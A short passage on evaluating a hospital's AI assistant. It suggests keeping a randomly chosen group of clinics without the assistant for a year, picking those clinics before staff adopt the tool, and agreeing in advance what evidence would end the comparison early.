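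The hospital could keep a randomly chosen group of clinics without the assistant for a year to measure the slower effects. People who are used to AI may refuse to give it up, as some developers did in METR's second trial, so the hospital would do better to choose these clinics before their staff and patients start using the assistant. It would also do better to agree in advance what evidence of harm or benefit would end the wait early.
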